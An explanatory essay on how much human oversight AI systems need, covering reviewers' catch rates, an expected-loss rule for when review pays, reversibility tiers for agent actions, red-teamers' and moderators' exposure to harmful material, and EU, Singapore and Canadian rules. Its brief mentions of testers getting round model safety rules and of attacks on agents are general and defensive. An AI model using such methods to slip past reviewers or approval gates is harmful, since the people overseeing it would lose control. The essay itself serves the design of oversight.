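# How much human oversight AI systems need, and how to protect the people who provide it

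## What is human oversight of AI, and who does the work?

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement that lets a person check, correct or stop what an AI system does. A radiologist provides it when she reads a head scan on which software has marked a suspected bleed, and so does a programmer who reads a command before letting a coding assistant run it. People who do this checking are reviewers, whatever their job title. Companies and public bodies rely on them because AI systems fail in ways their builders did not foresee, and because some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, require a person to oversee systems whose errors could do serious damage.

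*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which a person is explicitly assigned and trained to monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harms fewer and milder. Overseers therefore need to understand the system well enough to recognise problems and have enough power to act on them. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites this as an example of symbolic oversight in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).

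### The people, from training to use

Many of these people work on large language models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. These models first learn from an enormous amount of text, and people then help to shape their behaviour. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In preference selection, a worker typically reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and developers use these choices to train the model further.

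These workers are part of a large workforce of data labelers, who sort, tag or rate the material from which AI systems learn. Aapti Institute's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for the German development agency GIZ, describes labelers who outline objects for self-driving cars, transcribe speech, or mark the sentiment and intent of text. Most of them live in Africa, Asia and Latin America and work for outsourcing firms or online platforms, often on short contracts with little protection. Strictly speaking, labelers who rate a model's answers are overseeing AI, while those who outline pedestrians are not, since no finished system is running yet. Both jobs can involve disturbing material, which is one reason *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats annotation, moderation and red-teaming as a single kind of work.

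Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find its faults before someone with worse intentions does. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes how testers invent a way around the model's safety rules, obtain the harmful text or image, record what came out and how much damage it could do, and start again. Testers who do this well see worse material. Some of the work is role-play, in which the tester and the model build up the distressing content together. Testers may also have to study hate groups so that they can imitate them, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out.

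After a model is released, different people do the reviewing. If a social network uses a model of this kind to flag posts, for example, a content moderator decides whether the flagged text, picture or video may stay up. Moderators and red-teamers look at similar material, but red-teamers prompt a model to produce it, while moderators review what other people have posted and have little control over what they see next.

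Officials and clinicians instead receive AI output as a score or mark on a case they must decide. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and a rehabilitation programme, but the EDPS notes that they frequently followed the tool. Similarly, software highlights suspect regions of a scan and gives a probability of bleeding, but the radiologist makes the diagnosis, which a senior colleague may later audit. Gaube and colleagues also include people further from the decision, such as developers who watch for a gradual decline in the system's performance and compliance officers who can demand that the developers retrain it.

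The newest reviewers are ordinary users. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software as it goes, and someone has to be responsible for those steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the main drawback of this arrangement as approval fatigue, in which people who must click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced those requests by default on several subscription plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. Chatbot users have a looser version of the same duty. Providers warn them that the system can make mistakes and recommend that they check important information, so much of the oversight falls to them, as *AI Agents Push Humans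 Out of the Loop* (2026) observes. This fits the strict definition of oversight poorly, because nobody trained these users for it and many of them don't realize they have the role.

### In the loop, on the loop, after the fact

Oversight arrangements differ most plainly in what happens when the reviewer does nothing.

When a human is in the loop, no decision or action by the system takes effect until a person has approved it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate and gives the example of a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes. Someone who approves everything without thought is still in the loop, as long as the process cannot go on without her approval.

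With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. The same car may choose its own route around a traffic jam, and the driver can pick another if she dislikes it. So one driver can be in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes during the same trip. For emergency braking she is effectively neither, since the car brakes faster than she could react. She can only adjust beforehand how readily it brakes.

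After-the-fact review begins once the decision has taken effect. For example, a shop manager might read a sample of last week's chatbot answers every Monday morning. She can have the chatbot's instructions changed, and she may be able to apologise to a customer, but she cannot take back an answer that has already been sent. Baum and Laux classify this as "asynchronous" on-the-loop oversight, with daily logs and weekly audits as their examples. It deserves a separate name because it matters a great deal to the customer whether anybody could have stepped in beforehand. A weekly check is not after-the-fact review if an office holds back the week's decisions until somebody has checked them, because the check still comes before the effect. Periodic review suits work in which correcting an error can wait. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight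 in a less critical task, used this kind of review.

Other sources use these terms far more loosely. In computer science, a "human in the loop" may be someone who repeatedly labels the examples that are hardest for a learning program, or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation but never does. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces it to aviation, where the human prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the use of force, and to machine learning, where the human's answers are used in the next round of training. A user who approves an agent's commands may be doing all three at once.

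### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can miss a harmful case or stop a harmless one. With a head scan, the first error leaves a bleed untreated and the second may send a healthy patient for an unnecessary procedure. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from psychology for deciding from uncertain cues whether something is present. The reviewer gathers cues until they seem sufficient to justify stepping in. If she asks for less evidence, she misses fewer harmful cases but stops more harmless ones, and asking for more has the opposite effect. Telling her to be stricter therefore can't reduce both errors, but better information or greater skill can.

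In a hypothetical example, a service handles 1,000 cases, of which 20 are harmful. An automatic filter sends 100 cases to a reviewer and lets the other 900 through.

| What happens to the case | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter lets it through; no person sees it | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| The reviewer sees it and stops it | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| The reviewer sees it and lets it through | 3 | 75 | 78 |
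| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sending a case to a person is called escalation, and the escalation rate is the share of all cases sent to a person, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The catch rate is the share of harmful cases the reviewer stops, out of those she sees. She saw 15 and stopped 12, so her catch rate is 80%. The service as a whole stopped a smaller share, 12 of the original 20, or 60%, because five harmful cases never reached her. The 85 harmless cases that the filter sent her are false alarms. She cleared 75 of them and wrongly stopped the other ten.

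Accuracy is a poor substitute for the catch rate, because a reviewer who approved all 100 cases without reading them would be right 85 times and catch no errors. Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests should be read with caution for the same reason. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, and it may well be right, but it also acknowledges that most of the requests are probably safe, so an attentive user would approve most of them too. Telling the two kinds of user apart requires seeded cases, which are cases with known answers slipped in among the real ones. This is the usual way to measure a catch rate.

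### Attention and exposure

If the filter misses five of the 20 harmful cases, the reviewer sees 15 and, at a catch rate of 80%, stops 12. If she reviewed every case at the same catch rate, she would stop 16. But she would have ten times as much to read, and there is no reason to expect her catch rate to stay at 80%. If it fell to 50%, she would stop only ten. Reviewing everything stops more harmful cases only if her catch rate stays above 60%.

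The first of the two limits on human oversight is that people's attention runs out, and their accuracy falls with it. The relevant quantity is the review load, the number of cases or hours of checking that one person handles in a set period. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching. Active approval can also fail. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of control, and they expect it to become rubber-stamping when the volume is high. In Anthropic's own test of Claude Code, testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

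The other limit is the content of the cases. Exposure is the time a reviewer spends viewing, reading or hearing disturbing material at work, and it accumulates from one shift to the next. The Aapti Institute links repeated exposure to violent, abusive or graphic material with anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* warns of lasting symptoms in red-teamers, but there was still little direct evidence when it appeared, and the warning relies on research about moderators and other people whose work exposes them to trauma. Catch rates don't measure this harm, since a moderator could keep making correct decisions for months while her sleep gets worse.

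Review load and exposure to disturbing material can vary independently. A programmer who approves 200 file edits in an afternoon has a heavy load and no exposure. He will be tired and probably careless by the end, but the material won't upset him. A moderator who reviews 15 images of child abuse has a light load, whether measured in cases or minutes, but may still find the work very distressing. Limiting the number of cases per shift would help the programmer but do little for the moderator, who needs to see less of the material or see it in a less vivid form. Some reviewers face both problems, such as a moderator who works through hundreds of violent videos under a quota.

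Still, an organization has to plan the amount of oversight and the protection of reviewers together, because the rule that selects cases for review affects both. In the invented service, 100 cases drawn at random would contain about two harmful ones, while the 100 that the filter selects contain 15. If the harmful cases are violent videos, the filter spares the reviewer 900 cases, but about one in seven of the cases she sees is violent. A more precise filter would shorten the queue and raise that proportion. Lowering the filter's threshold enough to catch the last five harmful cases would lengthen the queue, and somebody would have to watch those five as well.

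## How much human review does a possible harm justify?

Reviewing a case is worthwhile when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. The comparison needs p, the chance that the case is harmful; L, the loss if it goes through; d, the reviewer's catch rate; and c, the cost of one review, including delay. If nobody looks at the case, the expected loss is p × L. If somebody does, a share 1 − d of the harmful cases still gets past her, so the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L, and the review itself costs c. Review is therefore the cheaper course when

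p × d × L > c

Suppose an AI system pays a company's invoices. One invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, and paying it would cost the company $50,000. Having a clerk check an invoice costs $5, made up of $4 for six minutes of her time and $1 for the delay. If she catches half of the frauds, each check prevents an average loss of $25. If she catches only 5%, each check prevents an average loss of $2.50, and the company would do better to skip it, even though fraud is just as likely and just as expensive.

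| Catch rate (d) | Loss prevented per check | Net of the $5 cost | Smallest p that justifies a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50.00 | +$45.00 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | $25.00 | +$20.00 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | $5.00 | $0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | $2.50 | −$2.50 | 1 in 500 |

The idea comes from factories. In 1986, the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a threshold for switching from inspecting nothing to inspecting everything, based on the cost of inspecting one item and the later cost of a defective one (Baudin, 2017). His rule has no term for the catch rate, d, which is reasonable if a gauge finds nearly every faulty bolt. People who check AI output are much less reliable than gauges, so the formula has to include d, and an organisation has to measure it rather than assume it.

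Reviewers also introduce errors. If the clerk wrongly stops 1% of good invoices, at $200 each in late fees and annoyed suppliers, that adds about $2 to the cost of every check. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) accounts for this by comparing the error rate before review with the error rate afterwards, including any errors the reviewer introduced. If review raises the error rate from one figure in 1,000 to two, it does harm even if it costs nothing. Lonkar offers a proof but no data on how often this happens.

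An error that the reviewer notices but fails to fix doesn't count towards d either. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of those flagged, so 64% of detectable errors are fixed. Failed corrections still take up review time. Relying on the flags alone, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target when reviewers corrected 60% of flagged errors, and 21 did when reviewers corrected all of them.

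A short check can be worth more than a thorough one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as the reviewer and told it that looking up a line took 3 minutes and that a missed error wasted 10 hours. Looking up all nine lines took 27 minutes and caught every planted error, so a full check saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained one. But a single lookup caught 32% of the errors. If 2% of drafts are wrong, unchecked errors waste an average of 12 minutes per draft. A full check takes more than twice that long, while one lookup takes 3 minutes and saves almost 4 on average. The 32% is a rough estimate from 25 defective drafts, but the same pattern will appear wherever the first minutes of checking find the most errors.

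Besides wages, the cost c should include the attention each extra case takes from the others in the queue and, if the material is disturbing, the harm to the reviewer.

### What belongs in the loss

L depends on both the severity of the harm and the number of people affected. Suppose a billing system puts the wrong price in a template and overcharges 1,000 customers by $50 each. The total is $50,000, the same as the fraudulent invoice, but a clerk who reads the bills one at a time sees only a $50 mistake and may reasonably let it go. The company should have the clerk check the template before any bills go out.

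L also depends on how much of the damage someone can undo. If the bank can recover $40,000 of a fraudulent payment, L falls to $10,000, and a clerk who catches half of the frauds now prevents an average loss of $5 per check, which is what each check costs.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count an AI agent's action as completely reversible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email that reveals a patient's diagnosis fails the last condition, however quickly the sender deletes it. Waghmare and Sufi treat severity separately from reversibility because a mistake can do serious harm before anyone corrects it. If an agency wrongly stops a family's benefits, it can repay the full amount six months later, but the family may have lost its flat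 by then.

Finally, L depends on how soon someone would notice the error without a reviewer. If an AI agent writes code that doesn't run, the next test will probably expose it within minutes. But when a system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, she may assume that she didn't qualify and never appeal. L should therefore be larger for errors that are likely to go unnoticed than their apparent size suggests.

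These are judgements, and they can determine the outcome. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires while checking agents' actions, counts missing an action that should be blocked as 50 times worse than a false alarm. With that ratio, the policy with the lowest total loss was to send everything to the human. According to the paper, a less extreme ratio would have shifted the result, so anyone using the rule should try several values of L before trusting the answer.

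### Why the largest losses get fixed tiers

Expected loss is a good guide for a company that handles thousands of similar cases and can absorb the bad ones, but a poor guide to losses the company would not survive. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 billion has the same expected loss as a 10% chance of losing $50,000, which is $5,000. Most large firms could pay out $50,000 many times over, but a $5 billion loss would bankrupt many of them, so they would have no later years in which to average it out.

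An average score can also hide a critical failure, and Lonkar proves that this is true of any weighted average. For example, a system that reads documents might get everything right except whether amounts are positive or negative, which it always gets wrong. If that item carries 10% of the weight, the system scores 90% and ranks above one that scores 85% on everything. Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of error, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset those errors.

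Under a system of fixed tiers, some actions always go to a person for review, some never do, and the expected-loss rule applies to the rest. Safety engineers have long divided risks in a similar way, into those nobody should accept, those tolerable once reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, and those too small to bother with. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets the Act's legal tiers along these lines.

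For AI agents, designers usually set the tiers by how reversible an action is. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which an agent and its user share a task, labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. It asks the user before uploading a file, scrolls a page without asking, and lets a language model decide whether to ask before clicking a button, since a click could do almost anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses twelve classes. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, merging code is partly reversible, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. The top class is creating further agents, because one mistake there can multiply.

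People don't always agree on how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools that agents can use, and one of them rated a sample of 150 again with help from an AI system. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. The two sets of ratings weren't independent, so the figures don't measure accuracy, but they show how much a rating depends on questions such as whether an outsider might have seen the change.

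Sorting by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of approvals either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded harmless runs and counted how often different policies would have interrupted the user. Their gate would have interrupted 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple policy based on whether the agent was reading or changing something. In 29 runs with a successful attack, their gate stopped the relevant action every time, while the simple policy stopped it in 18. The whole difference came from their gate treating web pages as a way for data to leak out.

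Tiers are also useful when nobody knows p. A new system has no record, and a company that has seen no fraud may set p to zero, which makes any review look wasteful. Lonkar correctly puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n independent cases without an error. A company with 300 clean invoices can therefore say only that p is probably below 1%, and at 1% even the clerk who catches one fraud in 20 prevents an average loss of $25 per check. To justify dropping a clerk who catches half of frauds, the company would need evidence that p is below 1 in 5,000, which means about 15,000 invoices without a fraud. It would need more if many of them came from the same supplier, because those tend to be right or wrong together. p can also rise once fraudsters learn that nobody is checking.

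### When another safeguard does more

Sending an action to a reviewer because it could be catastrophic doesn't make her more likely to catch a dangerous one. If she catches 5% of the dangerous cases, she approves the other 95%. The company may do better to make the loss smaller or impossible.

In the invoice example, it could bar the AI system from paying more than $5,000 at a time. If that caps the loss from a fraud, the expected loss per invoice falls from $50 to $5, saving $45 compared with the weak clerk's $2.50. A person would have to handle legitimate payments above $5,000, but there will be far fewer of those, and the person can check each one properly.

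Engineers have ranked safeguards this way for decades. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, an older edition of its system safety standard, ranks design for minimum risk first, then safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. Human review is a procedure, and it works only as well as the person doing it that day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes a similar position on banks. It argues that if a harm is irreversible and larger than the bank is prepared to accept, the agent must lack permission for the action altogether, or the action must go through a separate process with its own authorisation, because detection and plans for undoing the damage will not be enough.

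Making an action reversible is often the gentler option, because the agent can still do its work. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough state before any destructive step to undo it, as databases already do. This works inside systems the company controls, but it can't retrieve a sent email or a published message, so *Parallax* falls back on human approval for irreversible actions like these. Even local recovery needs testing. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file an agent had edited, they also wiped out whatever a colleague had added since. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if the changes were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to sort out overlapping edits.

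*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests a sensible order for combining these measures. Rules first block actions the agent must never take, further rules allow low-risk actions, and a person reviews only the rest. That review is justified if the action is valuable enough not to ban, hard to undo and possible for a competent person to judge. A large payment to a new supplier meets these conditions if the clerk can phone the supplier to check it.

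### Whose loss counts

An average can also hide who suffers the harm. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 invoices come from large suppliers and have a fraud rate of 0.05%. The other 100 come from small suppliers, whose identities are easier for criminals to fake, and have a rate of 0.55%. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, so the clerk with a 5% catch rate appears to be a waste of money. But each of her checks prevents an average of $13.75 in losses on small suppliers' invoices, compared with $1.25 on large suppliers'. If small suppliers go unpaid when a payment is diverted, a decision based on the overall average leaves them exposed to that loss without anyone having chosen to do so.

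Review often protects people other than those who pay for it. When a bank's software wrongly freezes an account, the bank may lose a customer worth $100 a year, while the customer may lose access to her wages. If the bank counts only its own loss, it will review far too little. L should include everyone's losses. Even then, a dollar total tends to undercount the harm to poor people, who have less money to lose and more trouble replacing it.

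Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that errors that fall unequally by race or gender raise serious concerns, but he points out that handing the decision back to people doesn't solve the problem, because human officials can distribute their errors just as unequally and make more of them. There is no purely technical fix either, because equalising one measure of false positives between groups generally makes another unequal. An organisation can at least calculate p, d and L separately for each group before it decides what to leave unreviewed, and it can refuse to accept a high error rate in one group just because the average is low.

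### Are some decisions owed a human judge?

The rule treats human review as a means of preventing loss. Some people object that a person facing a grave decision is owed a human judge even when the rule would not require one.

The U.S. Supreme Court has used something like this calculation. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it considered whether the government had to hold a hearing before it stopped a man's disability benefits. The Court weighed his interest in the benefits (roughly L), the risk of a wrongful decision and the probable value of extra safeguards (roughly p and d), and the burden on the government (roughly c). It decided that a full hearing afterwards was enough, partly because a claimant who won would receive all the back pay. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that this approach stressed questions of technique over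 questions of value.

The strongest form of the objection grants that a machine might make fewer mistakes. It holds that someone about to lose her liberty or her home should be able to put her case to a person who could be moved by it. She may have reasons the form has no field for, or she may accept that the rule applies and want an exception. She is also entitled to have an official answer for the decision, and software cannot do that. On this view, deciding without a human judge wrongs her even if a judge would have reached the same result, much as convicting a man without a trial wrongs him however clear the evidence is. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) similarly argues that decisions about people differ from other decisions because they involve emotional and moral considerations.

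Huq examines this idea for high-volume government decisions such as bail and welfare, and finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. He argues that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks that both can do, so accuracy is usually a reason to prefer the machine. He adds that a welfare applicant may be as baffled by a human bureaucracy as by an algorithm, and may find it more humiliating to have a powerful stranger rapidly air and rank her flaws than to receive an impersonal score. Huq concludes that people are owed a well-calibrated machine decision. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, goes further and suggests that people may one day demand machine decisions as a right.

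Huq's argument succeeds against a right that would cover every automated decision, but it is weaker against a right limited to the gravest ones. His point about dignity compares a machine with a hurried official, so it is as much an objection to hurrying as to human judgement. His own example also gives some support to human review. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check confused the facts, and one conscientious person looked into the result and found the error. Her case supports having a reviewer with the time and curiosity to investigate, which is quite different from a right to have just any human involved.

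A more damaging reply is that the human judge is often a judge in name only. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the ruling if she agrees. If she disagrees, she has to revise it, and the department investigates the discrepancy. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, let alone weigh what the claimant said, and agreeing is much less trouble than disagreeing. Such a referee would give the claimant little of the respect or the hearing that the objection requires. She would also carry the blame for a ruling she had barely examined. Green (2021) warns that policies requiring human oversight can let agencies and vendors shirk accountability for the harm their algorithms do.

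According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it, even if that is officially their job. The paper also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and have at least as much time as a competent person needs for the task.

The nominal reviewer is a reason to reject sham review, but not to reject the claim that people are owed a real human judge for some decisions. Where that claim holds, the expected-loss rule can't settle whether to provide a judge, though it can help with questions such as whether a hearing afterwards would come too late. The judge needs the time and authority to change the result, which will cost far more than $5 a case. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, therefore looks beyond the individual decision to human involvement before, after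 and above the loop. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right directs expensive human attention to the people who ask for it, but does nothing for those who never learn that they can ask. An agency that can't afford a proper hearing for everyone should offer one automatically where the loss is gravest and on request elsewhere, and tell people plainly when no human has judged their case.

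## What do laws and official frameworks require?

The European Union, Canada and Singapore have each issued rules or guidance on when a person must take part in an automated decision. All three base the amount of oversight on the possible harm, much as the expected-loss rule does, but they measure harm differently and leave different amounts to the organisation's judgement.

An invented case helps to compare these laws and frameworks. A family applies to a city for emergency aid. The city's AI system reads their tax and payroll records and proposes refusing aid because it counts wages from a job the mother lost in the spring. An official receives 60 of these proposals in an eight-hour day, which gives her eight minutes for each.

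### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers systems public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, including the city's. The duties are in Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

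Article 14(3) requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but gives no scale for measuring them. The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or both. Here, the software company might add a screen that lists the records behind each refusal, and instruct the city to have an official read those records.

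Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The official must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to override a proposal, decline to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or similar means. Of these abilities, understanding the system's limits would help this family most. If she knows that payroll records arrive three months late, she has a reason to ask about recent job losses.

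She must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A training session and a warning on the screen would arguably meet this modest requirement, but an official who knows about the bias can still confirm a refusal without opening the file.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a station camera against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. But if both trust the same high similarity score, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the second check will add much less. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate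 under EU or national law, and these are among the uses where a false match can do the most damage.

Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The city can't meet this duty by assigning an official who is forbidden to overrule the system. Whether "support" includes enough time is open to argument.

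None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amended the Act, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, they now start on 2 December 2027 for benefits and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

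Companies are also waiting for a technical standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. It was still under development in December 2025, when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), revised its non-binding guide to Article 14. The guide came out of a pilot in which, according to AESIA, Spanish companies tested twelve high-risk systems.

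One of the guide's worked examples is an aid-granting system very like the city's. AESIA recommends keeping a human in the loop, with a public official reviewing each application and setting the final amount, because the decision matters a great deal to the family and doesn't have to be immediate. It advises against letting a high-risk system decide first and having people reverse its mistakes later, since the damage may be hard to undo. AESIA calls that arrangement "human on the loop", though it is closer to after-the-fact review. The city should also log both the system's proposal and the official's decision, so that an auditor can see how often the two differ.

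AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether people notice them. For example, it might propose an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted error in live work could lead to a wrong decision. But officials may be more careful in a test than after reviewing dozens of files on an ordinary day. Planting errors in live work would give a better estimate of the share they normally catch, as long as somebody removes the errors before they take effect.

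### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the family. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

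Whether the family has this right therefore depends on what the official does. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, has issued guidelines on this. According to a summary by the privacy software company Sourcepoint, Article 22 doesn't apply if a person reviews the system's recommendation and considers other factors in the final decision, but that person's involvement has to be meaningful and not a token gesture. The Dutch regulator's guidance of July 2025 likewise requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An official who sees only the payroll records the system used can't do this, however long she spends on them. She also needs the mother's dismissal letter, or permission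 to phone the mother.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also looked beyond who formally made the decision. A German credit agency had calculated scores and passed them to lenders. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. By the same reasoning, the city could have trouble claiming that its official makes the decisions if she follows the system's proposal almost every time.

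Article 22 of the GDPR gives organisations a reason to provide as little human review as a regulator will accept, because adding a real human decision-maker frees them from the article's restrictions. The person affected may then get neither a careful review nor the right to ask for one under Article 22. The United Kingdom has since relaxed its version of the rule and now allows more automated decisions if people can request human intervention and contest the result. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, rubber-stamping a recommendation still doesn't count as meaningful involvement, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

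### Singapore's grid and Canada's scores

Under Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework of 2020, an organisation places a decision on a grid according to the probability and severity of the harm it could cause, and uses the result to choose how closely a person should be involved. A shop's product recommendations are low on both and can run unattended. Wrongly refusing someone emergency aid is a severe harm, so a city would have good reason to keep an official in the loop even if its system rarely made mistakes.

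The two sides of the grid correspond to p and L in the expected-loss rule, but the grid omits d, the reviewer's catch rate. Two cities with equally risky systems would be placed in the same square even if officials in one caught 80% of wrongful refusals and officials in the other caught 5%.

Singapore extended this approach to AI agents in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry, describes the result as guidance for organisations. In the version updated in June, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

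- The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and a person work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database.
- The agent works alone and stops for approval only when something fails or a step is critical, such as a payment over a fixed limit or the deletion of a database.
- The agent works without approval while a person observes, and auditors may check its actions afterwards.

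IMDA, the government agency responsible, accepts that continuously overseeing everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. If an agent handled the family's application from start to finish, the city could let it collect the records on its own but require the official's approval before it sent a refusal.

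To guard against automation bias, IMDA also recommends monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. Neither figure is conclusive by itself, but if the official confirmed 60 refusals in a row, taking four seconds on each, the city would have good reason to investigate.

Canada's scheme is more formal and is compulsory for federal institutions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four impact levels, which determine whether a person must make the decision. The human-involvement rules below come from the 2023 text.

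| Level | Score | Usual effect of a decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | System may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | System may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | People intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision |

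The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025. Its summary in *Progress on AI in government* lists improvements to transparency, senior-level accountability and testing, but no change to this rule. Human involvement still increases with the impact level, according to the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that produces the score.

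Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting people or setting up an appeals process. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for these 41 questions, the tool lowers the risk score by 15%.

That discount can remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. Suppose the family had applied for a federal benefit instead, and the system behind it scored 95 points, or 56%. That would put it at Level III, where an official must make the final decision. The discount lowers the score to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II, where the system may refuse the family by itself. Good safeguards are a sensible reason to relax oversight, but some of the questions that earn the discount concern matters such as privacy, and privacy safeguards would not correct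 the mother's outdated wages.

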